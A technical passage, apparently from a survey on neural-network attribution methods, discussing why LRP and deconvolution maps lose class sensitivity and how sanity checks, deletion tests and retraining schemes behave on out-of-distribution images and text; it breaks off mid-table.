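
Consider a network with two neurons in every layer and the same matrix each time:

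$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

If all the relevance starts at the first top neuron, the layer below receives (0.7, 0.3). If it starts at the second, the layer below receives (0.4, 0.6). One layer further down, the results are (0.61, 0.39) and (0.52, 0.48), and after five layers they are (0.572, 0.428) and (0.570, 0.430). The reason is that

$$Z \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = 0.3 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

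so every layer multiplies the difference between the two results by 0.3. After $n$ layers it is $0.3^n$, or about 0.002 for $n = 5$. If the two top neurons stood for "cat" and "dog", their maps would be almost identical.

Sixt and colleagues prove a general version. Let $A_1, A_2, \dots$ be non-negative matrices that approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Their product then approaches a matrix of rank one, $c\,\gamma^\top$, whose columns are all multiples of a single vector $c$. Applied to any starting vector $v$, it gives

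$$c\,\gamma^\top v = (\gamma^\top v)\, c$$

The starting vector affects the scale of the result, and possibly its sign, but not its pattern. Software usually rescales heatmaps before displaying them, which hides the change in scale.

Geometrically, the columns of a non-negative matrix span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix gives non-negative weighted sums of these columns, so the new columns lie inside the old cone. Sixt and colleagues show that the widest angle between columns never grows and, under the stated conditions, shrinks to zero.

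Real networks have finitely many layers, but convergence can be fast. In simulations with random non-negative matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16, the columns of their product became indistinguishable at the computer's precision after seven multiplications. Convolutions slow convergence. A filter that covers one position never mixes positions, so the patterns converge separately at each position and the upper layers can still determine which part of the image gets more relevance. Larger filters overlap, which gradually removes this influence too.

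Negative shares can prevent convergence. If the columns were (1.4, −0.4) and (−0.2, 1.2), which each also sum to 1, each layer would multiply the difference by 1.6 instead of 0.3. The map would still depend on the class, but small disturbances would also grow.

### Tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50

To measure convergence in trained networks, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two random vectors and propagated both down through the network. They computed the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 if both vectors point in the same direction. They used 200 ImageNet validation images and five random vectors per image. Most of the modified rules they tested, including the z+ rule, LRP-αβ with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, reached a similarity of at least 0.99. LRP-αβ with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$ converged less on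 VGG-16, but its maps were noisier. Even in a network with only six weight layers, the median similarity for the z+ rule was above 0.999999.

Another test used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, to compare the map for an image's correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. SSIM was close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. For a photograph with a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, the z+ maps for the two animals, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, differed by 0.000371 in L1 norm.

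The gradient, LRP-0 and DeepLIFT do not converge. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each influence the other. When the researchers removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged as well, which supports their view that negative relevance prevents convergence. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad also avoid convergence because they average ordinary gradients.

These results cover only some of the LRP maps in the 2015 experiment. Samek and colleagues used LRP-αβ with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, so those maps may have depended little on the upper layers. LRP-ε keeps the signs of the contributions, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it should behave much like LRP-0. Sixt and colleagues did not test $\varepsilon = 100$, so it is unclear whether the good results with that setting had the same cause.

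### Deconvolution as partial image recovery

Deconvolution needs a separate analysis because it applies a ReLU to the backward signal, so it is no longer a chain of fixed matrices. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) begins with guided backpropagation in a small convolutional network with random weights. A filter $w$ affects the map at an image patch $y$ only if it was active there, which requires $w^\top y > 0$. Among random filters that meet this condition, the parts perpendicular to $y$ point in all directions and cancel on average, while the parts along $y$ all point the same way and add up. The average active filter therefore resembles the patch, regardless of the class and without any training, and the combined patches approximately reproduce the picture.

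On the order of 1,000 filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1 when each filter covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colour channels. A fully connected network would need far more neurons, because each neuron takes the whole image as input. In experiments, 64 convolutional filters produced a clearer image than 70,000 fully connected neurons.

Deconvolution gives only noise in such a random network if there is no pooling. When max-pooling is added, the neuron it selects is usually active, so the recorded switches have much the same effect as the on/off mask that deconvolution lacks. Deconvolution then behaves approximately like guided backpropagation and also recovers the image.

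In a trained network, the recovery is partial. First-layer filters respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges disappear, and higher layers filter out further patterns. Nie and colleagues compared maps for two randomly chosen classes on 10,000 ImageNet images. In both a trained and an untrained VGG-16, the average distance between the two maps was much larger for sensitivity maps than for deconvolution or guided backpropagation.

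One experiment used an adversarial input, a photograph of a panda altered slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby (a fur hat). The sensitivity map changed considerably, while the deconvolution and guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same. The deconvolution map therefore fails to show that the decision changed, although a faithful map need not change everywhere.

### Weight-randomisation tests

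One objection to edge detectors is that their output does not depend on the network's weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps have the same problem. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting with the top layer and working down, and compared each new map with the original. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained.

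On Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, randomising the weights changed the gradient maps but not the guided backpropagation maps. In the gradient × input maps, the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomised, because multiplying by the pixel values puts the picture into the map. But the rank correlation between the signed maps before and after randomisation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. With absolute values, the maps still looked similar. Part of the guided backpropagation result came from a software bug. Sixt and colleagues found that it kept those maps identical even when the randomisation reached the early layers, but they confirmed that guided backpropagation is insensitive to the last layer.

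Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on data with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95 percent of them. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, even though the labels were unrelated to its shape.

The 2018 study did not cover deconvolution or the z+ rule. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested more methods on VGG-16 and found that deconvolution, guided backpropagation, deep Taylor decomposition and a preset that combines several LRP rules were insensitive to the weights of the higher layers. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that the LRP map of a bird still showed the bird's structure after several blocks of layers were given random weights.

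*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) measures the faithfulness of the maps separately from their stability. As the randomisation moved down the network, infidelity rose sharply from the second or third layer on, while max-sensitivity, the measure of stability, hardly changed. Checking stability alone would have missed the change.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

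The strongest criticism of these tests comes from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), a group that includes several developers of LRP. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* reports that randomisation tests and deletion tests rank the methods differently. For the deletion test, the group replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions of each image with blurred copies, using 1,000 ImageNet images and three modern architectures. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients on this test, but the gradient-based methods did better on the randomisation tests.

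One reason is that noisy maps score well on randomisation tests. SSIM depends on the covariance between two maps, and two unrelated noise patterns have a covariance of zero. A method that returned fresh noise every time would therefore look highly sensitive to the weights. It would also look sensitive under the mean squared difference if both maps were scaled to an average square of 1. Unrelated maps with a mean near zero then differ by about 2, and the gradient scored close to that value. Since gradients in deep networks can resemble noise, their good results may be partly due to noise rather than faithfulness.

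Another objection is that a faithful map should change only partly when only some layers are randomised. If the trained lower layers don't respond to a patch of smooth water, no upper layer can make that patch matter, whatever its weights. Binder and colleagues demonstrated this by giving random weights to the layers of VGG-16 above the twelfth. Lakes and grass remained irrelevant in the LRP maps, as they should. In ResNet-34, skip connections carry activations past the randomised layers. When the researchers randomised a single layer, the class scores still clearly correlated with the original ones, so a similar map was appropriate.

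They also prove that strongly active neurons tend to stay influential under random weights. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons feed the same neuron, and every activation in one group is at least $K$ times as large as any in the other. If the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's contribution exceeds it with a probability of at most

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan K$$

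which is about 3 percent for $K = 10$. Regions that activate the lower layers strongly therefore tend to stay prominent in the map. The random weights can still reverse the sign of their contribution, so tests that compare absolute values miss part of the change. Binder and colleagues cite earlier work in which integrated gradients passed the test once the signs were kept. They also cite *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which attributes some failures to the choice of task.

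Binder and colleagues accept the basic idea of the test but recommend using it only to check whether the weights affect the map at all, not to rank methods that pass. They suggest two fixes: comparing maps only on features that the lower layers respond to, and leaving out whatever passes through skip connections. They acknowledge that these fixes are hard to define formally or depend on the architecture.

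These objections weaken the randomisation tests more than the theorem. Sixt and colleagues also changed the class while keeping the trained weights, and the z+ maps for the cat and the dog were almost identical. Noise cannot explain this similarity, and a faithful method should distinguish the two animals even if both maps leave out the background. A method that is insensitive to the class can still succeed in a deletion test. Most ImageNet photographs contain one main object, so if a map highlights that object for every class, the test will still delete important regions.

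### Mixed rules

Practitioners now usually combine several LRP rules, which could restore class sensitivity by keeping negative relevance in the upper layers. Sixt and colleagues tested LRP-0 in the fully connected layers with LRP-αβ in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, randomizing the upper layers' weights now changed the maps, but mostly in how strongly each part of the image appeared. The fine pattern within each part stayed much the same, because convergence began where LRP-αβ was first applied. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the combination did not prevent convergence across the whole image.

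Contrastive LRP subtracts a map for all other classes from the map for the chosen class. This removes what the maps have in common, but if they are almost identical, the remainder is a small difference between large numbers. Contrastive excitation backpropagation introduces negative values only at the last layer. Sixt and colleagues found that this method increases class sensitivity, but they argue that additional fully connected layers would undo the increase.

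Mixed rules have a better record on faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey report that mixing rules gives more faithful maps than any single rule. But in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024), combining LRP-ε in the upper layers with the z+ rule in the lower layers performed only about as well as LRP-ε alone. Neither result shows that the maps' fine details depend on the class.

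LRP can be class-sensitive in small networks. Samek and colleagues applied it to a digit classifier without pooling and asked for evidence that an image of a 3 was a 9. The map marked the missing stroke at the upper left as evidence against a 9 and the missing stroke at the lower left as evidence for a 9. Deconvolution could not make this distinction because it discards negative signals.

### Predictions for unfamiliar images

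Continuity and insensitivity to the upper layers would each make z+ and deconvolution maps change less than gradients on out-of-distribution inputs, so measuring how much the maps change can't distinguish the two explanations. The explanations differ in what the maps still reveal about the decision.

If the maps change less because of continuity, they should still follow the network's decision on unfamiliar images, including differences between classes. If the reason is insensitivity, they should keep highlighting edges and objects that the lower layers detect, even when the upper layers respond differently. That would be a serious defect on out-of-distribution inputs, because the maps could fail to show the part of the network that had changed most. Kang and colleagues traced the drift towards constant predictions to the later layers.

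A deletion test with exchanged maps could separate the explanations. Let $m_c$ be the map for the predicted class $c$ and $m_k$ the map for another class $k$. The test removes regions in the order given by each map but measures the fall in the score of class $c$ both times:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AOPC}_c(m_c) - \mathrm{AOPC}_c(m_k)$$

If $\Delta$ is clearly positive on SUN397, the map contains information about the class. If $\Delta$ is close to zero while both maps beat the random baseline, a general preference for prominent objects is enough to explain the result. The scores for two classes may depend on the same regions, so the test should use images where they depend on different ones. These can be found by covering each region in turn and recording how both scores change.

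| Comparison on unfamiliar images | Prediction if continuity is the reason | Prediction if insensitivity is the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Map for another class | Clearly worse than the map for the predicted class | Almost as good |
| Map from a copy of the network with random upper layers | Clearly worse than the original map | Almost as good |
| Edge detector | Clearly worse than LRP and deconvolution | Close to deconvolution |

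The answer may differ between methods. Deconvolution and the z+ rule have shown strong insensitivity on familiar images, so explaining their results by continuity would need direct evidence. LRP-ε with a large $\varepsilon$ is more informative because it combines continuity with signed contributions. Repeating the test with two random relevance vectors for $\varepsilon = 100$ on both MIT Places and SUN397 would show whether the upper layers still influence its maps.

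## Deletion tests on data from new domains

Deletion tests also work on text, where they remove words instead of image regions. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) ran such a test on a kind of review the model had not seen in training and compared every attribution method with a random baseline.

They trained BERT to judge how favourable a review is, using six datasets in two groups of three. The first group contains film review sentences from SST, longer film reviews from IMDB and restaurant reviews from Yelp. The second contains Amazon reviews of digital music, musical instruments and pantry goods. Datasets in the same group have the same labels, so a model trained on one can classify the other two without further training. Moving between them is a moderate covariate shift. The SST model had an F1 score, a measure of accuracy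 that weighs all classes equally, of 90.1 on SST, 84.3 on IMDB and 87.9 on Yelp. The Amazon models lost between 3 and 11 points outside their own domain.

The study covers five attribution methods. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT work as described earlier, and the last two use a baseline of zeros. The fourth uses BERT's attention weights as scores. The fifth, scaled attention, multiplies each attention weight by the derivative of the output with respect to that weight.

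### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Let $R$ be the set of words that an attribution ranks highest. As in the earlier example, sufficiency keeps only $R$ and comprehensiveness deletes it, but this study normalises both scores. Write $p(x)$ for the probability of the predicted class on the full text, $p(R)$ for its probability when only $R$ is kept, $p(x \setminus R)$ for its probability without $R$, and $p(0)$ for its probability on a sequence of zeros. Apart from some clipping that keeps the values in range, the scores are

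$$\mathrm{Suff} = \frac{p(R) - p(0)}{p(x) - p(0)}, \qquad \mathrm{Comp} = \frac{p(x) - p(x \setminus R)}{p(x) - p(0)}$$

Higher scores are better for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for the full review and 0.5 for an all-zero input. If the top words alone give 0.8, sufficiency is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. If the review without them gives 0.7, comprehensiveness is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Chrysostomou and Aletras computed both scores for the top 2, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the words and averaged them, much as the AOPC averages over steps.

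### Raw scores and margins over random

Chrysostomou and Aletras expected the scores to fall outside the training domain, but many rose. Each group has three models, and each model has two new domains, which makes twelve out-of-domain cases in total. Comprehensiveness was higher than in the model's own domain in eight of these cases for gradient × input and in ten for a random ranking. A higher raw score therefore does not show that the attributions became more faithful, and Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend judging a method by how far it exceeds the random baseline.

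The table gives comprehensiveness for three of the six models, with the margin over random in brackets.

| Trained on | Tested on | Random | Gradient × input | DeepLIFT | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SST | 0.19 | 0.26 (+0.07) | 0.25 (+0.06) | 0.39 (+0.20) |
| SST | IMDB | 0.23 | 0.27 (+0.04) | 0.27 (+0.04) | 0.54 (+0.31) |
| SST | Yelp | 0.21 | 0.24 (+0.03) | 0.24 (+0.03) | 0.48 (+0.27) |
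| Yelp | Yelp | 0.12 | 0.15 (+0.03) | 0.16 (+0.04) | 0.20 (+0.08) |
| Yelp | SST | 0.17 | 0.22 (+0.05) | 0.21 (+0.04) | 0.24 (+0.07) |
| Yelp | IMDB | 0.19 | 0.23 (+0.04) | 0.23 (+0.04) | 0.34 (+0.15) |
| Pantry | Pantry | 0.20 | 0.25 (+0.05) | 0.15 (−0.05) | 0.42 (+0.22) |
| Pantry | Music | 0.19 | 0.23 (+0.04) | 0.15 (−0.04) | 0.41 (+0.22) |
| Pantry | Instruments | 0.24 | 0.30 (+0.06) | 0.23 (−0.01) | 0.52 (+0.28) |

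For the SST model, gradient × input scores slightly higher on IMDB than on SST, but its margin over random shrinks from 0.07 on SST to 0.04 on IMDB and 0.03 on Yelp. For the Yelp model, the margin grows from 0.03 on Yelp to 0.05 on SST. Across all twelve out-of-domain cases, the margin shrinks in eight, grows in three and stays the same in one. Because the published scores have two decimals, rounding can shift the difference between two margins by up to 0.02, and only the two changes for the SST model are larger than that.

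The two measures can also give conflicting results for the same case. When the Yelp model is tested on SST, the margin of gradient × input grows for comprehensiveness but falls from 0.01 to zero for sufficiency.

The scores of a method and of the random baseline may rise together partly because both formulas divide by $p(x) - p(0)$, which shrinks when the model is less confident about the full text. If $p(0)$ is 0.5, a fall of 0.1 in probability counts as 0.25 when the model starts at 0.9, but as 0.5 when it starts at 0.7. Text length may also contribute, since one word is 6 percent of an average SST sentence and 0.4 percent of an average IMDB review. But length can't be the whole cause, because the random score rose both when the SST model was tested on IMDB and when the IMDB model was tested on SST.

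### DeepLIFT against methods that use the derivative

Chrysostomou and Aletras did not test LRP or deconvolution. The closest method they tested was DeepLIFT, which sends differences in activation back through the layers under its own rules. If such rules helped on unfamiliar inputs, DeepLIFT should improve relative to gradient × input outside the training domain. For comprehensiveness, it tied with gradient × input in five of the twelve out-of-domain cases and did worse in the other seven. For sufficiency, it did better in five cases, all in the first group of datasets, and worse in all six Amazon cases.

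In the 2015 experiment, the derivative-based sensitivity maps scored below the random baseline on the unfamiliar images. Here, gradient × input never scored below random on either measure, while DeepLIFT scored below random on comprehensiveness in five out-of-domain cases. The gradient × input and 2015 results are only loosely comparable, because gradient × input keeps the sign and the feature values, which sensitivity maps discard.

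Two other results count against the idea that relying on a single point is the main weakness. Integrated gradients averages the derivative over a path, yet its out-of-domain comprehensiveness was at most 0.02 above that of gradient × input. Scaled attention was by far the best method and beat the random baseline in every case. It uses the derivative at a single point, although with respect to attention weights instead of the words themselves.

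DeepLIFT did better in a different test, in which Chrysostomou and Aletras trained new classifiers whose only input was the words an attribution method had selected. In eleven of the twelve out-of-domain cases, DeepLIFT's words gave a more accurate classifier than those of gradient × input. For classifiers trained on IMDB and tested on Yelp, the F1 scores were 79.4 with DeepLIFT and 69.0 with gradient × input. When the methods had to select one continuous passage instead of separate words, gradient × input scored higher for the same pair of datasets, with 73.8 against 69.2. The test shows whether the selected words carry information about the label, but not whether the original model used them. The accuracy of these classifiers was not consistently related to sufficiency or comprehensiveness.

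DeepLIFT was also much less stable than gradient × input when the training data changed. When a model trained on IMDB and one trained on Yelp were given the same IMDB reviews, their top tenth of words overlapped by 59 percent with gradient × input and by 14 percent with DeepLIFT, compared with 10 percent for random rankings. Some of the disagreement between models may be legitimate, because models trained on different domains can rely on different words. In one review of an instrument, "Work great and sound good", scaled attention highlighted "sound good" for the two models trained on music-related products and mostly "Work great" for the model trained on pantry products. The high overlap with gradient × input may also come partly from the input term, since all the models start from the same pretrained BERT and probably keep similar numerical values for each word.

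The ranking of methods depends on the network too. Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, used the same datasets but trained BERT to have smaller gradients and to resist small changes to its input. They also masked words with low attributions during training and trained the attention weights to be closer to the output of integrated gradients. With their SST model, the margins over random rankings were much wider and DeepLIFT moved ahead. On Yelp, comprehensiveness was 0.22 for random rankings, 0.48 for gradient × input and 0.59 for DeepLIFT. The extra training may have made the gradients steadier, but it also trained the network on masked text, which could widen the margins by itself.

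### How deletion changes the input

Because deletion can itself create an out-of-distribution input, the network's score may fall either because the evidence is gone or because the altered input confuses it. Let $x'$ be the input after deletion and $f^*$ the score of a comparable network whose training included such inputs. The fall then has two parts:

$$f(x) - f(x') = \underbrace{f(x) - f^*(x')}_{\text{lost evidence}} + \underbrace{f^*(x') - f(x')}_{\text{damage}}$$

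Subtracting the random baseline removes the damage only if random deletion does as much damage as deletion in attribution order. This is plausible when the damage depends on how much is missing, but less plausible when it depends on what is missing or where.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to this way of stating the problem. They argue that there is no ambiguity about why a single trained network's score fell, because the drop is that network's response to the replaced features. The score $f^*$ belongs to a different network. A deletion test on out-of-distribution inputs is therefore still faithful to the network in the strict sense that it measures how the network reacts to them.

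Hase and colleagues object that readers expect an attribution to reflect what the network learned from its data, which such tests do not measure. Their example is a BERT model that classifies single words as positive or negative. Deleting the word means replacing it with BERT's mask token, which never appears in this training data, so the model's output for the mask depends largely on its starting weights and training settings. Suppose the model gives "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If the mask happens to score 0.50, deletion lowers the score by 0.45. If the mask happens to score 0.90, deletion lowers it by only 0.05 and the word appears almost irrelevant, although the model learned the same thing about it.

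### Retraining after deletion

One remedy is to train the network on altered inputs too. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker and colleagues (2018) proposed remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, which deletes the highest-ranked share of features from every training and test image, trains a new network on what is left and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply, the deleted features were informative. Hooker and colleagues train five networks at each deletion level to average out random variation between runs, so testing ten levels would take 50 training runs for each attribution method.

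The main drawback of retraining is that the test no longer examines the original network. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the AOPC measures a particular network, while ROAR measures which features matter in the dataset. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the accuracy the new network can reach depends on how much information about the class remains in the altered images. If an image holds the same evidence twice and the original network used only one copy, the new network can learn to use the other, so accuracy stays high even though the attribution was right.

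The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the class. If an attribution always covers the object and the fill is a uniform colour, the fill has the object's outline, and the new network can learn to classify images from it. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a variant called ROAD that fills the gaps with noisy interpolated values, which makes the outline harder to detect.

ROAR does not separate pointwise methods from whole-network propagation either. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), retrained networks kept full accuracy on CIFAR-10 until 70 percent of the pixels were removed, whether the ranking came from integrated gradients, DeepSHAP or guided backpropagation. Methods with smoother maps did much better. When the researchers smoothed their own method's maps, its result improved to match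 the best, so smoothness itself seems to improve ROAR scores.

Retraining a model on data from a new domain also means that the domain is no longer new to the model. Chrysostomou and Aletras left out retraining for this reason, since they wanted to test models on domains absent from the models' training data.

### Training on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues instead prepare the network for deletion during training. They add a second copy of every example to each training batch, with the same label but only 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on normal text by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on text with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

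Masked training changed the deletion scores a great deal. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, comprehensiveness fell from 55.8 points with ordinary training to 31.6 with masked training for explanations that Hase and colleagues found by trying random sets of words. They explain that deletions that push a network's confidence close to 0 or 1 are easier to find when the network has never seen such inputs. Much of a high comprehensiveness score can therefore come from the network's unfamiliarity with inputs that have words deleted.

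The method must be applied during training, so it cannot help with a network that is already in use. It also produces a different network, which may rely on different words. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) also warns that a network trained this way may behave the same on original and altered inputs, which would leave a deletion test with little to measure. EVAL-X avoids changing the original network by training a separate one on randomly masked inputs and using it to score attributions. But an attribution can be faithful to the original network and still score poorly on the separate one.

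### Realistic infilling and other removal schemes

Another approach is to replace deleted features with plausible ones. For text, a language model can generate words for the gaps, and the test can average the classifier's output over many such replacements. Hase and colleagues compared this with four simpler schemes: replacing words with the mask token, replacing them with zeros, cutting them out of the text, and blocking BERT's attention to them. They deleted the same random words under each scheme and used the remaining accuracy to judge how unfamiliar the altered input was to the network.

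The mask token and blocked attention did best. Infilling was regularly more than 10 points worse than the better of these two, even though it takes a lot of compute. A likely reason is that the suggested words can add evidence for another class, which lowers accuracy even though the text looks natural. Zeros did up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT on SST. Chrysostomou and Aletras used zeros for the blank text in their normalisation, so $p(0)$ may partly reflect how BERT happens to react to an input it has never seen. After masked training, the differences between schemes almost disappeared.

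In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how far masked time series drift from the data. They kept the part of each series that an explanation marked as important and filled the rest with zeros, the average value, values sampled from the dataset, or the output of a generator trained to stay close to the data. They compared the results with the original series using estimated density, which shows whether a series lies where real ones are common, and KL divergence and maximum mean discrepancy, which measure how far apart two distributions are.

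Across four synthetic datasets and three measures, the generator came closest to the original data in eleven of twelve comparisons. The exception was maximum mean discrepancy on the dataset SeqComb-UV, where sampled values were closest, at 0.009 against 0.078 for the generator. Sampled values were the farthest fill on that dataset by the other two measures, so how realistic a fill looks can depend on the measure.

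The choice of fill also changed the outcome of a deletion test. Zheng and colleagues removed the top 10 percent of features from recordings of brain activity and measured the classifier's AUROC, which is 1 for perfect separation of the classes and 0.5 for guessing.

| Ranking | Average value as fill | Zeros as fill |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.939 | 0.940 |
| Dynamask | 0.816 | 0.361 |
| TimeX | 0.852 | 0.454 |
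| TimeX++ (the paper's own method) | 0.845 | 0.355 |

A lower value means that the ranking found more important features. Dynamask scored best when features were replaced with the average value, and TimeX++ when they were replaced with zeros, but both leads are within the margin of error. The difference between the columns is much larger. Zeros at highly ranked positions pushed the classifier's performance below chance, which suggests that they acted as evidence for the wrong class. At random positions, zeros did no more harm than average values. The damage here seems to depend on where the zeros are, so subtracting the random baseline would not remove it.

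Comparing several removal schemes takes less compute than other precautions because it requires no new training. If one attribution method scores best under every scheme, its lead is unlikely to be due to the values that replace the deleted features. If the ranking changes between schemes, the test cannot be used to determine which method is more faithful. The schemes can still share a bias, since the network may not have been trained on inputs altered by any of them.

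### When the input was unusual to begin with

Deletion normally moves a familiar input away from the training data. An out-of-distribution input is already far from that data, and deletion can move it closer or farther away. If a photograph is unusual because of a patch of glare, covering the patch may make it more like the training data. The network might then become more confident in the class, and the test would count the glare as evidence against that class even if the glare had only disrupted the network's processing. If the whole photograph is unusual, covering parts of it with noise makes it unusual in a second way, and the combined effect on the network may not equal the sum of the separate effects.

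The remedies are also weaker on data from new domains. Masked training teaches a network to handle gaps only in familiar text. An infilling model trained on familiar data will tend to replace unusual content with ordinary content, so it removes what makes the input unusual as well as the evidence. For an image from SUN397, a generator trained on MIT Places could turn an unusual room into a typical one. The damage term in the equation can thus differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so a change in the raw score between them is weak evidence about faithfulness.

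In *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025) studied methods that explain a prediction by selecting a small set of image regions, one at a time. Their new method estimates the network's uncertainty by adding noise to its weights and measuring the resulting gradients in each layer. It then gives priority to regions for which these gradients are similar to those of the training images.

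The experiment used a classifier trained on CUB, a collection of bird photographs, and tested it on three kinds of unfamiliar images: birds from another collection (NABirds), objects that are not animals, and CUB photographs with added noise and distortions. Deletion removes the selected regions in order and measures the area under the class-probability curve, so lower is better. Insertion adds them to an empty image, so higher is better. The results below are for one way of dividing the images into regions.

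| Test images | Insertion, older method | Insertion, new method | Deletion, older method | Deletion, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| NABirds | 0.523 | 0.556 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Objects | 0.311 | 0.349 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Altered CUB | 0.368 | 0.380 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that existing methods become much less reliable under shift. The insertion scores fit this conclusion, but the deletion scores are better on all three unfamiliar sets than on CUB. A loss of confidence could produce both patterns. If the network gives the class half its usual probability at every step, the areas under both curves halve, which makes insertion look worse and deletion look better even if the ranking of regions is just as good. A random ranking on the same images would show how much of the change comes from confidence, but the comparison does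 not include one.

The comparison between the two methods is more reliable because it uses the same network and images. The new method improved insertion by 1.7 percent on CUB and by 6.2 percent on NABirds without making deletion worse. In a second experiment, which moved an object detector from everyday scenes to the small photographs of CIFAR-100, the new method raised insertion from 0.086 to 0.124, but deletion got worse, from 0.028 to 0.105.

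### Deleting features inside a language model

Deletion tests can also remove parts of a network's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder represents the activations of one layer as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers treat each direction as a feature. A transcoder uses the input to one block of the network to represent the block's output in the same way. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether dictionaries learned from ordinary text remain faithful on unfamiliar text.

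The deletion tests used two language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, and three kinds of unfamiliar text: web pages from after the models' training, financial filings, and prompts that provoke false answers. The tests measured comprehensiveness by removing the 32 most important features, recording how far the score of the predicted word fell, and dividing this by the fall after removing all features. The result can exceed 1 if the remaining features, on balance, opposed the prediction.

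Lim and colleagues argue that a shift in the text rotates the main directions along which activations vary, so the old dictionary no longer matches them. Their method rotates the dictionary onto the new main directions, then refits it to about 2,000 activations from the new text, without changing which features are active or how strongly. For transcoders in GPT-2, comprehensiveness on the prompts that provoke false answers rose from 0.74 with the original dictionary to 0.96 with the adapted one. On financial filings, it rose from 1.03 to 1.62. A new dictionary trained on the unfamiliar text scored only 0.53 on the prompts, lower than the original dictionary.

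These figures compare explainers on the same unfamiliar text, so they show the benefit of adapting a dictionary more clearly than how much faithfulness the original dictionary had lost. The researchers chose the settings for each kind of text partly by comprehensiveness on separate held-out examples. They did not compare the features with random features.

In one of their control experiments, a better geometric match did not mean greater faithfulness. On the prompts, rotation alone completely closed the measured gap between the dictionary's directions and the new main directions, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting after the rotation reopened part of the gap and raised comprehensiveness to 0.96.

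## Controlled tests with matched networks and known answers

Some experiments avoid the ambiguity of deletion tests by keeping the image fixed and changing the network, so any difference between the attribution maps comes from the network. Others use images in which the researchers know where the evidence for a class is, or know that a visible mark provides no such evidence.

### The same image in networks trained on different data

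In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo and colleagues used four networks to compute attribution maps for clothing images from Fashion-MNIST. One network was trained on Fashion-MNIST and the others on MNIST digits, on photographs of birds and dogs, and on ImageNet, so the clothing images were out-of-distribution for those three. For each of 190 images, they compared the Fashion-MNIST network's map with each of the other three maps.

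They measured visual similarity with SSIM, which compares two maps window by window and averages the results. If a window has average values $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ in the two maps, variances $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$, and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, then

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that keep the denominator away from zero. They also computed Spearman's rank correlation, which sorts the pixels of each map from lowest to highest and correlates the two sets of ranks. It is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

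| Method | SSIM, MNIST network | SSIM, birds and dogs | SSIM, ImageNet | Rank correlation, MNIST network | Rank correlation, birds and dogs | Rank correlation, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (sensitivity map) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
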